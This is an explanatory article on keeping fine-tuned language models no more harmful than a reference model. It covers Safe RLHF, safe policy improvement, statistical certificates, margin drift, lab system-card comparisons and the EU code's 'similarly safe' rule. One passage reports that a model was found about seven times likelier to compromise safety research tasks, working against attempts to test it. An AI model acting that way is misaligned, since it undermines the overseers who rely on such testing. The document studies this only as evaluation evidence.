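# Keeping a Fine-Tuned Language Model No More Harmful Than Its Reference Model

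## The constraint and its background

A large language model is a neural network that writes text in reply to a prompt. After its first, general training, developers usually train it further on a smaller set of examples or feedback before deploying it, so that it follows instructions, summarises notes or writes code in the way they want. This further training, called fine-tuning, changes the network's numerical weights. The same weights that improve its summaries also affect whether it helps someone write malware, so fine-tuning can make a model more useful and more harmful at once.

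One remedy is to require that the tuned model do no more harm, by a stated measure, than a reference model its developers already accept. The reference model is often the one that training started from, and sometimes the one now in service that the tuned model would replace. A model that meets this requirement can still be harmful. For example, if the reference model helps with fraud in a third of cases, the tuned model may do so just as often. The main difficulty is finding out whether the tuned model meets the requirement.

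### What ordinary fine-tuning does to harm

Qi and colleagues reported in 2024 that fine-tuning on common instruction-following data, with nothing harmful in it, also weakened a model's safeguards. Screening out malicious training data is therefore not enough to keep fine-tuning from making a model more harmful. Later measurements give a better idea of how large this effect is.

Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, built their own safety-trained model so they would know what data it had been trained on. They took Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, taught it to follow instructions on 52,000 conversations, and mixed in about 7,700 examples of safe replies to harmful prompts. On HEx-PHI, a standard set of harmful requests, an automatic classifier marked 3.33% of this model's responses as harmful. Fine-tuning the model on harmless data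 raised that share to 32.33% with Alpaca, a collection of general instructions and answers, and to 29.67% with SAMSum, a set of chat conversations with summaries. For a 13-billion-parameter version, the share rose from 9.00% to 38.00% with Alpaca and 53.33% with SAMSum.

Mixing safety examples into the fine-tuning data reversed most of this increase. When 3% of the data were safety examples, the 7B model's rate after fine-tuning on SAMSum was 2.67%, below its initial 3.33%. When 1% were examples that tied safe replies to a secret trigger phrase, its rate after fine-tuning on Alpaca was 3.67%. These percentages are all multiples of 1/300, so the difference between 3.33% and 3.67% is probably a single response, and the two percentages can't show whether the fine-tuned model is worse than the original.

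A much larger study found a smaller and less regular effect. Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, fine-tuned four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Mistral and Gemma) on two cleaned conversational datasets. They used methods that freeze the original weights and train a small addition. LoRA and IA³ put that addition inside the network, while Prompt-Tuning and P-Tuning put trainable vectors in front of the input. They dropped 10 of the 264 tuned models for numerical failures and 19 that could no longer hold a conversation, which left 235. The test was again HEx-PHI, here with 330 prompts in 11 categories. A second model, LLaMA-Guard 2, judged the responses.

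The share of safe responses fell by 2.58 points on average, which was not statistically significant, but results varied by model, fine-tuning method and harm category. Gemma, which started at 92% safe, got worse in all 11 categories, and its overall decline was significant. P-Tuning also lowered safety in all 11 categories, whereas LoRA and IA³ each improved it in six. Results for Mistral had a standard deviation of almost 15 points. Two of the steepest drops were in child abuse content and adult content, where the original models had been among their safest. Taraghi and colleagues then trained 96 more models on programming exercises, and the overall decline in safety was significant.

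The two studies differ on the size of the effect, perhaps partly because they used different models. A safeguard built from fewer than 8,000 examples may well be more brittle than the one Meta gave Llama 3 in two rounds of safety training. Both studies also rely on automatic judges, and Taraghi and colleagues note that dropping failed models may hide some of the worst cases. The disagreement matters less than it seems to, because a developer deploys one model and a mean over 235 models is a poor guide to any one of them. On this evidence, knowing that a dataset is benign isn't enough to predict whether fine-tuning on it will make a model more or less harmful, so the developer has to constrain and measure the model being deployed.

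### Policies, rewards and costs

Most of the vocabulary for doing so comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with choosing actions for reward. A policy, in that field, is a rule that assigns a probability to every action in every situation. A language model fits the definition. The situation is a prompt $x$, the action is a whole response $y$, and a model with weights $\theta$ gives that response the probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. Since the model writes token by token (a token is a word or part of one), this is a product of smaller probabilities:

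$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t}).$$

The same prompt can draw a refusal on one occasion and instructions on the next. Harm is therefore an average over prompts and responses.

In supervised fine-tuning, the simplest kind, developers supply the responses they want and adjust $\theta$ to raise the average of $\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ over them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback instead uses comparisons. People look at two responses to one prompt and pick the better, $y^+$ over $y^-$. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that each response has a hidden score $r$ and that the chance of preferring one depends on the gap between the scores:

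$$P(y^+\succ y^-)=\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A person is equally likely to choose either of two responses with equal scores, and has about an 88% chance of choosing the one that scores 2 higher. Developers fit a reward model $r_\phi$, which is a network, to such choices by minimising the average of $-\log\sigma(r_\phi(x,y^+)-r_\phi(x,y^-))$. The model can then score any response for helpfulness without further human judgement.

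A single score of this kind runs into trouble when helpfulness and harmlessness pull apart. If a prompt asks how to commit a crime, a complete answer is the more helpful one and a refusal the less harmful. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, therefore asked annotators the two questions separately and trained a second network, the cost model $C_\psi$, on the answers about harm. Their annotators also labelled each response safe or unsafe, checking it against 14 categories of harm. With $y_w$ for the more harmful response of a pair, $y_l$ for the less harmful, and $s=+1$ for an unsafe response and $-1$ for a safe one, the cost model minimises the average of

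$$-\log\sigma\big(C_\psi(x,y_w)-C_\psi(x,y_l)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_w C_\psi(x,y_w)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_l C_\psi(x,y_l)\big).$$

The last two terms use the labels to set the zero point of the cost scale, pushing the scores of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below it. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score changes no prediction, and a rule like "average cost at most zero" has no clear meaning for a model that has learned from comparisons alone. A relative requirement depends less on where zero is set, because subtracting the reference model's average cost from the tuned model's over the same prompts cancels any constant added to the scores, even one that varies from prompt to prompt.

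Developers also need a measure of how far fine-tuning has moved the model. The standard one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

which is zero when the two models give every response the same probability and positive otherwise. In the usual training objective developers maximise average reward minus $\beta$ times this divergence, because a model that chases reward with no such penalty tends to end up writing worse responses. The divergence does not measure harm. Suppose a reference model has only two responses to a dangerous prompt, a refusal with probability 0.9 and a harmful answer with probability 0.1. A tuned model that doubles the harmful answers to 0.2 has a divergence of 0.044. One that eliminates them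 has a divergence of 0.105, more than twice as much.

### Three strengths of the same constraint

Let $J_C(\pi)$ be the average cost of a policy's responses on prompts from a distribution $\mathcal D$. The harm difference is then

$$\Delta(\theta)=J_C(\pi_\theta)-J_C(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

and the margin $\varepsilon$, which may be zero, is the largest harm difference that still counts as "no worse". "The tuned model is no worse than the reference" can mean three things, and they differ a great deal in strength.

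The weakest is a training target. Developers look for weights that solve

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb E\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi_\theta)\le J_C(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\varepsilon .$$

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives the common version of this problem, which uses a fixed threshold $\tau$ in place of the reference model's cost. Dai and colleagues had started with a stricter constraint, a cost of at most zero for every response to every prompt. They constrained the average instead because reinforcement learning gave them no straightforward way to guarantee the stricter condition. The optimiser cannot compute even the average exactly, so it works with an estimate from sampled prompts and responses and pushes that estimate towards the limit.

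The weights $\theta$ that training produced either satisfy $\Delta(\theta)\le\varepsilon$ or do not, whether or not anyone knows which. Computing $\Delta(\theta)$ exactly would require evaluating every possible response to every prompt in $\mathcal D$.

The strongest is a certificate, a statement that the harm difference is at most $\varepsilon$ for a named harm measure and a named distribution of prompts, from a procedure that issues such a statement wrongly with probability at most $\delta$. Write $\mathrm{alg}(D)$ for whatever the whole procedure, training and checking together, returns when it runs on data $D$. The requirement is

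$$\Pr\big(\Delta(\mathrm{alg}(D))\le\varepsilon\big)\ \ge\ 1-\delta .$$

The procedure also meets the requirement if it approves nothing. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier et al., 2025) applied this kind of guarantee to language models, again with a fixed threshold. When its procedure returns "No Solution Found", developers can go back to the base model.

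The probability $1-\delta$ is over the data that the procedure might have drawn. With $\delta=0.05$, this does not mean that 95% of responses are harmless or that an approved model has a 95% chance of meeting the constraint. If a developer's training method produced only models that break the constraint, a valid procedure could still approve one in twenty of them, and every approved model would violate it.

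Reaching the training target does not certify that a model satisfies the constraint. For example, let cost be 1 for a harmful response and 0 for any other. Suppose the reference model is known to respond harmfully 5% of the time, the margin is zero, and the accepted failure probability $\delta$ is 0.05. The trained model's true rate is 8%, so it violates the constraint. The developer checks the target on 100 training prompts, with one response each, and accepts the model if at most 5 responses are harmful. The model passes this check about 18% of the time, more than three times $\delta$.

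That figure is also too optimistic, because it treats the 100 prompts as a fresh sample. Training has already adjusted the model to do well on those prompts, and a developer will usually have tried several versions. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) gives the simplest case. If an algorithm tests two policies on the same data, each with an error chance of $\delta$, and returns whichever passes, the chance of returning a bad one can be as high as $2\delta$. The paper instead uses one part of the data to choose a single candidate and keeps the rest to test it once.

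A tuned model may be less harmful than its reference but lack a certificate because the developer has too few test prompts to show it.

### Safe policy improvement

The idea that a new policy should perform at least as well as the old one predates its use on language models. It developed in batch reinforcement learning, where an algorithm learns from a fixed log of past decisions, such as those of a hospital or an advertising system, and cannot try anything out. The policy that produced the log, called the baseline, works tolerably, and a bad replacement could do damage for months before anyone noticed.

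In the 2015 paper, Thomas and colleagues let the user name a floor $\rho_-$ on performance and a failure probability $\delta$. With $\rho(\pi)$ for the true average return of a policy, the algorithm satisfies

$$\Pr\big(\rho(\mathrm{alg}(D))<\rho_-\big)\le\delta,$$

where returning "No Solution Found" never counts as a failure. Put the floor at the present policy's performance and this becomes a promise not to do worse than now. They stress that calling a policy safe, in this sense, is a statement about what the data entitle one to believe, and that the policy itself may still be bad. The price is data: the method tends to need more of it than ordinary reinforcement learning before it will propose any change.

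The chance of accepting a bad policy also depends on how many times one runs such a procedure. The 2015 paper included a version that improves a policy repeatedly, and gave a bound of $2\delta$ on the chance of ever accepting a bad one over $k$ rounds. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, corrected this to $\min\{1,k\delta\}$. At $\delta=0.05$, the bound reaches 1 after twenty rounds and no longer guarantees anything, though Thomas adds that it may not be tight.

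The constraint on language models descends directly from *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2017), which separated the objective to maximise from the behaviour to limit. The user chooses any measure of undesirable behaviour, and with probability at least $1-\delta$ the algorithm does not return a policy that increases it over the initial policy. If the initial policy is the reference model and the measure is average cost, this guarantee is the certificate above with $\varepsilon=0$. The paper called algorithms with guarantees of this general kind Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*.

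One test of the Seldonian algorithm used a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The policy sets the insulin dose before a meal, and the outcome to avoid is hypoglycaemia, or dangerously low blood sugar. A standard algorithm often proposed treatments that made hypoglycaemia more common, even though its reward included a penalty for it. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it could improve on the initial treatment with three to six months of data. The penalty did not work as a limit in this simulation because a treatment that caused more hypoglycaemia could still earn a higher total reward.

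Another line of work built the protection into the policy itself. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, count how often each action appears in the log in each situation. Where the count falls below a threshold, the new policy copies the baseline's probability for that action; elsewhere it is free to improve. For a baseline $\pi_b$ the guarantee has the form

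$$\Pr\big(\rho(\pi)\ge\rho(\pi_b)-\zeta\big)\ge 1-\delta,$$

so $\zeta$ plays the part of the margin. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, showed that a version of this survives when nobody has the baseline and the algorithm must estimate it from the log, at the cost of a larger $\zeta$ and a larger $\delta$.

The form of this guarantee carries over to language models more easily than the method does. Laroche and colleagues quote a count that is enough, if every situation and action reaches it, to make copying unnecessary:

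$$N=8\left(\frac{V_{\max}}{\zeta\,(1-\gamma)}\right)^{2}\left(S\ln 2+\ln\frac{2SA}{\delta}\right),$$

where $V_{\max}$ bounds the return, $\gamma$ discounts later rewards, and $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of situations and actions. Take a grid of 25 squares with four moves, $\gamma=0.95$, $\delta=0.05$ and $\zeta$ at a tenth of $V_{\max}$. The formula gives about 8 million observations of every move from every square. The algorithm can run with a much lower threshold, at the price of a weaker guarantee. With open-ended prompts, though, most situations turn up once or never, and a policy that copies the baseline wherever data are scarce would copy it nearly everywhere. That leaves the other approach, which is to train freely and then test the average.

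Both of those guarantees concern a single measure of performance. Satija, Pineau and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Objective SPIBB*, extended the idea to several objectives, each of which must hold up against the baseline at the same time:

$$\Pr\big(\text{for every } k:\ J_k(\pi)-J_k(\pi_b)>-\zeta\ \big|\ D\big)>1-\delta .$$

Here $J_k$ is the policy's average return on objective $k$. Satija and colleagues explain why it is not enough to require that a weighted sum of the objectives not fall. If helpfulness rises by 10 and harmlessness drops by 3, the equally weighted sum rises by 7, so the new policy passes even though it is more harmful than the old one.

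Their experiments support this. They used 100 random grid worlds in which an agent had to reach a goal and avoid pits. A method failed if the agent did worse than the baseline at either task. With $\delta=0.1$, maximising the weighted sum failed often no matter how much data it had, while both of their constrained methods failed less than one time in ten.

They also used hospital records of 20,954 patients to learn treatments for sepsis, with survival as one objective and avoiding treatments that doctors had rarely tried as the other. When they put all the weight on survival, the unconstrained policy raised the estimated survival score from the doctors' 64.8 to 97.7, but its penalty for rare treatments doubled, from 13.6 to 27.6. A constrained policy kept the penalty at 13.4 but reached a survival score of only 66.1, losing nearly all of the apparent gain. It is unclear how much of that gain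 was real, since the scores are estimates from old records and the unconstrained policy relied on treatments for which there was little data. Still, the result suggests that requiring a policy to do no worse than the baseline on every objective can leave little room for improvement.

The constraint on language models is somewhat weaker than this. It requires the model to be no more harmful than the reference model, and helpfulness is maximised without a required minimum. As in the multi-objective version, the baseline always satisfies the constraint. The reference model's harm difference from itself is exactly zero, so it qualifies for any margin of zero or more. A fixed threshold on harm, by contrast, may be one that no available model can meet.

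## Choosing the reference model, the harm measure and the margin

The constraint $\Delta(\theta)\le\varepsilon$ is undefined until developers choose a reference model, a measure of harm and a margin. They need to choose all three before training, because a developer who chooses them afterwards can often find a combination under which the finished model passes. The failure probability $\delta$ does not account for that search.

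### Which model is the reference

Each stage of a language model's training leaves a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, that could serve as the reference. The earliest is the pretrained model, which has learned to continue text but not to answer questions. It may not be the most lenient choice, even though it has had no training in refusal. If a user asks how to make a poison, it may list similar questions or change the subject, and a judge will mark that harmless. A tuned model that has learned only to answer coherently could then be more harmful than its reference.

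Fine-tuning usually starts from a model that already follows instructions. Using that model as the reference isolates the effect of the new training, which suits a company that adapts someone else's model and is responsible only for what its own data changed. But it also permits every harm the starting model already does, which matters when fine-tuning happens in rounds. In the experiment by Hsiung and colleagues, a safety-trained model responded harmfully to almost a third of the test requests after a single round of fine-tuning on harmless data. A developer who started a second round from that model and used it as the reference could approve a new model that was just as harmful.

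Keeping the safety-trained checkpoint as the reference for both rounds would rule that out, because the tuned model then can't lose what safety training gained. This requirement can be very strict. If the checkpoint refuses nearly everything, its harm rate is close to zero, and a more helpful model has almost no room for mistakes. Developers also have to measure the checkpoint's harm rate rather than trust its label, since in at least one experiment the safety-trained reference was more harmful than the model before safety training.

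For users, the most relevant reference is the model now in service, because the comparison shows whether its replacement would leave them worse off. The new model need not be derived from the old one, and it may be far more capable. Equal harm rates can then hide an increase in harm, because a judge may mark both working and flawed instructions for an attack as harmful, even though the working ones are more dangerous. The harm reference can also differ from the model in the KL penalty, so developers can penalise divergence from the starting model while limiting harm to that of the model in service.

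The choice also includes the setting in which the two models run. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released that September. A system card is the testing report that a developer publishes with a new model. Anthropic gave the model clearly harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, and counted the responses that did not facilitate the harm. It did this through the API, the interface programmers use, with no system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message), and again with the system prompt of its consumer site, claude.ai. Subtracting the published rates gives the harm difference in percentage points, and a positive number means that Fable 5.1 was more harmful.

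| Reference model | API, no system prompt | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | +1.67 ± 0.75 | −0.99 ± 0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +2.00 ± 0.75 | −0.33 ± 0.11 |
| Claude Fable 5 | +2.27 ± 0.76 | +0.01 ± 0.11 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | +2.42 ± 0.76 | not available there |

The ± figures combine Anthropic's intervals for the two models as if their errors were independent. Through the API, the new model is more harmful than all four older ones. On claude.ai, the same weights are less harmful than Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, and about as harmful as Fable 5. Neither column includes Anthropic's extra production safeguards, such as real-time monitoring. A developer who sells API access can't rely on the second column, because API customers write their own system prompts or use none.

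### What to count

Anthropic measures harm as the share of responses graded harmful, which is easy to interpret but counts all harmful responses equally. Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 on the API came from requests about illegal substances. In one case, the model declined to name an injection dose and then described how to make an injection safer. Anthropic deliberately grades conservatively and flagged many responses like this, even ones that discouraged drug use. Each counted as much as a working recipe for a weapon would have. With a more lenient grader, the harm difference might have been much smaller.

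The average score from a cost model does reflect the degree of harm, with higher scores meaning more harm, but many small improvements can outweigh a few serious failures. Suppose that on 100 prompts a tuned model lowers the scores of 98 responses by 0.1, perhaps by refusing more firmly, and raises the scores of the other two by 4, enough to turn them from safe to harmful. The average score changes by $(-9.8+8)/100=-0.018$, so the model passes with a zero margin even though the share of harmful responses has risen by 2 percentage points.

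Cost scores learned only from comparisons also have an arbitrary zero point. It can even differ between prompts, because annotators compare only answers to the same prompt. One training run might give the tuned model an average cost of −0.3 and the reference −0.5, while another that fits the same data equally well might give 0.7 and 0.5. The tuned model meets a fixed limit of zero in the first run but not in the second. The harm difference is 0.2 in both, because the shift in zero point cancels in the subtraction. When the zero point varies between prompts, the shifts cancel exactly only if both models answer the same prompts. With two separate samples from the same distribution, they cancel only on average and add noise to the comparison.

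Even after subtraction, the scale of the cost scores depends on the annotators. If one response has a cost score 1 higher than another, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that an annotator will judge it more harmful about 73% of the time. Careless annotators choose closer to 50–50, so a cost model trained on their choices gives smaller gaps for the same pair of responses. A margin of 0.2 could therefore be stricter with one cost model than with another. Rescaling the scores does not affect a zero margin. For a positive margin, it is safer to use the share of responses judged harmful, and a developer can still train against the cost score and test on that share.

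The choice of tasks can matter more than the choice of scale. When Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026, it said they responded to prompts much as its earlier models had. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* notes that the same card also reports that the UK's AI safety institute found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, which means working against attempts to test it. Simula, a Norwegian research institute, objects that the card reports such regressions without emphasis, under a reassuring headline. A certificate based on harmful prompts could have been correct and still have missed this regression.

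### How large the margin is

The margin is the largest increase in harm over the reference model that the guarantee allows. It can be zero, which rules out any increase, or a positive amount such as half a percentage point.

With a margin of zero, a tuned model must be clearly less harmful than its reference to pass the test reliably. A model exactly as harmful as the reference satisfies the constraint, but no test of realistic size can distinguish it from a model that is very slightly worse. A valid procedure may approve the slightly worse model at most 5% of the time (with $\delta=0.05$), so it will also reject the equally harmful model about 95% of the time. With a positive margin, an equally harmful model is below the limit by the full margin, and a large enough test can show this, though the number of prompts needed grows quickly as the margin shrinks.

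In the claude.ai comparison between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5, the interval for the harm difference runs from about −0.10 to +0.12 points. The result is inconclusive with a zero margin, but Fable 5.1 passes easily with a margin of 0.5 points.

But half a point is a large allowance in that setting. Fable 5 responded harmfully to 0.46% of the requests, so the margin would let its successor do so more than twice as often. On the API, where Opus 5's rate was 3.66%, the same margin allows an increase of about one seventh. For a service that receives a million harmful requests a day, half a point means up to 5,000 more harmful responses daily. A developer can use statistics to work out how much testing a given margin requires, but has to judge how much added harm the gain in usefulness is worth, and should write that judgement down before seeing the results.

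### Ten updates in a row

Margins add up when each new model becomes the reference for the next. Suppose that a model responds harmfully to 3% of test prompts, and that its developer makes ten updates, each allowed 0.5 percentage points over its predecessor. Writing $\pi_0$ for the original model and $\pi_k$ for the model after update $k$,

$$J_C(\pi_{10})-J_C(\pi_0)=\sum_{k=1}^{10}\big[J_C(\pi_k)-J_C(\pi_{k-1})\big]\le 10\times 0.5=5\text{ points}.$$

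If each update may raise the harm rate by 0.5 percentage points over the previous model, ten updates can take it from 3% of prompts to 8% even though each one met its constraint. If all ten models had to stay within 0.5 points of the original, none could exceed 3.5%. Increases under a proportional margin compound, so ten increases of 10% each multiply the harm rate by 2.6, taking it from 3% to 7.8%.

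The failure probabilities also add up. The 5-point limit depends on all ten certificates. If each has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as 50%, by the same reasoning as in Thomas's correction. With a fixed reference, the limit on the tenth model depends only on the tenth test, so its failure probability stays at 5%.

A zero margin at every step would prevent the drift, provided each constraint really held. It would also work as a ratchet, since every reduction in harm becomes the limit for the next model. A fixed reference has no ratchet. If the ninth update had brought the rate down to 1%, a reference fixed at 3% would let the tenth raise it to 3.5%. A developer can avoid both problems by requiring

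$$J_C(\pi_k)\le\min\big\{J_C(\pi_0)+\varepsilon_0,\;J_C(\pi_{k-1})+\varepsilon_1\big\},$$

which caps the total increase and also catches a sudden loss of earlier gains. To do this, the developer has to keep the original model and rerun it whenever the tests change. The sum above is valid only if $J_C$ means the same thing at each step. If the prompts or graders change between updates, and nobody retests the older models, even the 5-point limit no longer holds.

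### How laboratories compare new models with old ones

The leading laboratories compare each new model with its predecessors and rerun older models. In its September card, Anthropic notes that earlier models' results differ from those in previous cards because of routine changes to its evaluations. It reports intervals for its results on harmful requests but sets no margin that a new model must meet on them. Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests "somewhat more often" than recent models, but released it, noting that the claude.ai system prompt substantially reduces the problem.

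Without a margin, failing to find a significant difference can be mistaken for evidence that the new model is no more harmful. On longer conversations about child safety, Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately in 84% (± 6) of cases on the API and Mythos 5 in 89% (± 5). Anthropic calls the results for recent models "within the margin of error". If these are 95% intervals with independent errors, Fable 5.1's rate of inappropriate behavior could be anywhere from 3 points lower to 13 points higher than Mythos 5's. That range is too wide to show whether Fable 5.1 is worse, and a smaller test would have been even less likely to find a significant decline.

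OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) relies on the same inference at one point. It reports that Astra is "on par with or better than" GPT-5.6 Sol across all safety evaluations. Astra did worse than Sol in the hate category on harmful requests that include images, but OpenAI describes the decline as not statistically significant. The card gives 95% intervals for its fixed set of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals.

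OpenAI also built its main benchmarks around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well, and it told the attacker models that wrote the jailbreaks to defeat past GPT models. The resulting prompts are a demanding test of the new model, but they make the comparison unfair to the old one. If two models each fail on 5% of prompts, independently of each other, then on the prompts where the old model failed, it scores zero and the new one scores 95%, although they are equally harmful overall. OpenAI acknowledges that it expects low refusal rates from the older models on the jailbreaks, and that these rates do not represent performance in ordinary use. Part of Astra's advantage may be real, but these prompts can't show how much.

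OpenAI's reference model can also change while keeping the same name. The card reports scores for the latest versions of earlier models, and these may differ from the scores at launch. This is reasonable for a comparison with the model now in service, but a fixed reference requires preserving a particular set of weights.

Google DeepMind publishes less detail. Its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, from February 2026, lists safety results as changes, such as +0.11% for multilingual safety and −0.33% for image-to-text safety, without uncertainty intervals, so readers can't tell whether a change of 0.11% is more than noise. It warns that automated safety results vary and that the figures aren't comparable with those in earlier cards. In July, Google DeepMind (2026) described Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model for controlling robots, as performing "similarly to Gemini 3.5 Flash" on its content policies.

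It is hard to tell from a series of such verdicts how much harmfulness has changed overall. In June Anthropic called Mythos 5 similar to its predecessors, and in July it described Opus 5 as comparable to Opus 4.8 on harmlessness. For the September card, it tested Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 together. Their harmful response rates on the API, in order of release, were 2.91%, 3.66% and 5.33%. These models are not successive versions in a single line, since Opus and Mythos are separate product lines, and the rates did not rise steadily on claude.ai. But the increase on the API showed up only because Anthropic ran all three models on the same test.

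*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the system card for Anthropic's Fable 5.2, makes a related complaint about how the company judges biological risk. Mowshowitz says that scores rise moderately with each model and Anthropic decides they haven't crossed the next threshold, but readers don't learn what score would have crossed it. Mowshowitz still agrees with the decision on Fable 5.2 and with most of the earlier ones. The complaint is about dangerous capabilities rather than rates of harmful responses, but a margin fixed in advance would answer it in either case.

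### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" models

The European Commission's code for general-purpose AI (GPAI), the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), lets developers do less checking of a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". Developers compare one version of each model, separately for each large-scale risk, such as help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks. The code is a voluntary way to comply with part of the EU's AI Act. It applies only to the most advanced models, and the chairs who led the drafting assumed that this would mean 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

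A model can qualify as a safe reference without the full risk assessment if it was on the market before the chapter appeared in July 2025. A later model must have completed the assessment, with its risks found acceptable and a report sent to the Commission's AI Office. In both cases the developer must know enough about the model and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. Under the code, developers are presumed to know enough about their own models.

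The new model then has to meet three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for the risk to come about.
- Its scores on relevant benchmarks are all lower than or equal to the reference's, "within a negligible margin of error", though the developer may disregard minor capability gains that do not materially raise the risk.
- No known difference between the models, for instance in their capabilities, tendencies or safeguards, could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk, and there are no other reasonable grounds to suspect one.

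In judging the last two, the developer must allow for uncertainty with a "sufficiently wide safety margin". So the code has two margins that work in opposite directions. If $\hat\Delta$ is the measured difference in benchmark scores, $\varepsilon$ the negligible excess and $u$ the allowance for uncertainty, a natural reading of the rule is

$$\hat\Delta+u\le\varepsilon .$$

A small or noisy test makes $u$ larger and the condition harder to meet, whereas under a rule of "no significant decline" the same test would make approval easier. The code does not specify $\varepsilon$, $u$ or a failure probability. If a developer chose $u$ so that $\hat\Delta+u$ was a 95% upper confidence limit, the result would be close to a certificate in the sense used here, though it would apply to benchmark scores.

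Those scores seem to measure mainly what a model can do, since lower scores count as safer. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals without adding to its knowledge, in which case its scores could stay the same. The third condition covers tendencies and safeguards, but only where the developer knows of a difference or has reason to suspect one. A developer who never measures harmful response rates may not find such a difference.

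The code appears to limit drift over successive updates. If a developer skipped parts of the full assessment because a model was "similarly safe", then on a plain reading that model can't serve as the next reference, because its assessment is incomplete. Each comparison is therefore with a fully assessed model or one from before July 2025. If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the skipped parts of the assessment.

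Developers have good reason to want the status. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), they do not need independent evaluators for a model already shown to be comparably safe. They can also skip the six-monthly update of the model's safety report if the model qualifies on every identified risk, and the institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that they need not publish a summary of that report. They must still justify the comparison to the AI Office, but without an outside evaluator the justification may rest entirely on tests that the developer chose, ran and interpreted itself.

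## Training with a cost model and a Lagrange multiplier

A developer can begin training after choosing a reference model, a harm measure and a margin. Most of the methods below build on Safe RLHF, for which Dai and colleagues developed the separate reward and cost models described earlier. Safe RLHF uses a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ to weight the cost score against the reward score, and adjusts it during training. The multiplier rises while the model exceeds its harm limit and falls while the model is below it.

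### Safe RLHF step by step

Dai and colleagues began with Alpaca-7B, an instruction-following model with 7 billion parameters that responded harmfully to about half of their test prompts. They trained it in three rounds. In each, they drew three to six responses per prompt from the current model and paid annotators to label and rank them. They then fitted a new reward model and a new cost model to the labels and rankings, and trained the language model using both. Before the second and third rounds, they also tried to provoke harmful answers from the latest model and added the prompts that succeeded to their prompt set.

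Asking about helpfulness and harm separately made the annotators more consistent. They agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, but only 61.7% when giving a single overall preference. The safe and unsafe labels were essential for setting a threshold. A cost model trained only on comparisons classified responses as safe or unsafe with 55.4% accuracy, not much better than guessing. Training on the labels as well raised accuracy to 95.6% in the first round and about 85% in the next two.

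The language model then had to keep its average cost below a limit $\tau$, which was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two. With $J_R$ for average reward and $J_C$ for average cost, Dai and colleagues turned this into

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \big[-J_R(\pi_\theta)+\lambda\,(J_C(\pi_\theta)-\tau)\big].$$

If the average cost exceeds $\tau$, the bracket grows without bound as $\lambda$ increases. If the cost is below $\tau$, the bracket is largest at $\lambda=0$, where only the reward counts. The weights that minimise this maximum therefore give the most helpful model within the limit.

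In practice two updates alternate. For the model, Dai and colleagues sampled responses, scored them with both networks, and used PPO (a standard reinforcement learning algorithm) to raise $(r_\phi-\lambda C_\psi)/(1+\lambda)$ minus a KL penalty. Dividing by $1+\lambda$ keeps the training signal from growing along with the multiplier. For the multiplier itself they used

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+\alpha\,\lambda_k\,\big(\hat J_C-\tau\big),$$

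where $\alpha$ is a step size and $\hat J_C$ is a moving average of recent cost scores. The logarithm keeps $\lambda$ positive, and it also makes $\lambda$ move faster when it is already large. With $\alpha=0.04$, as in the later rounds, and a cost 2 above the limit, one update takes $\lambda$ from 5 to about 7.5, but from 0.1 only to 0.101. A multiplier that has sunk close to zero during a quiet stretch is therefore slow to respond when harm returns.

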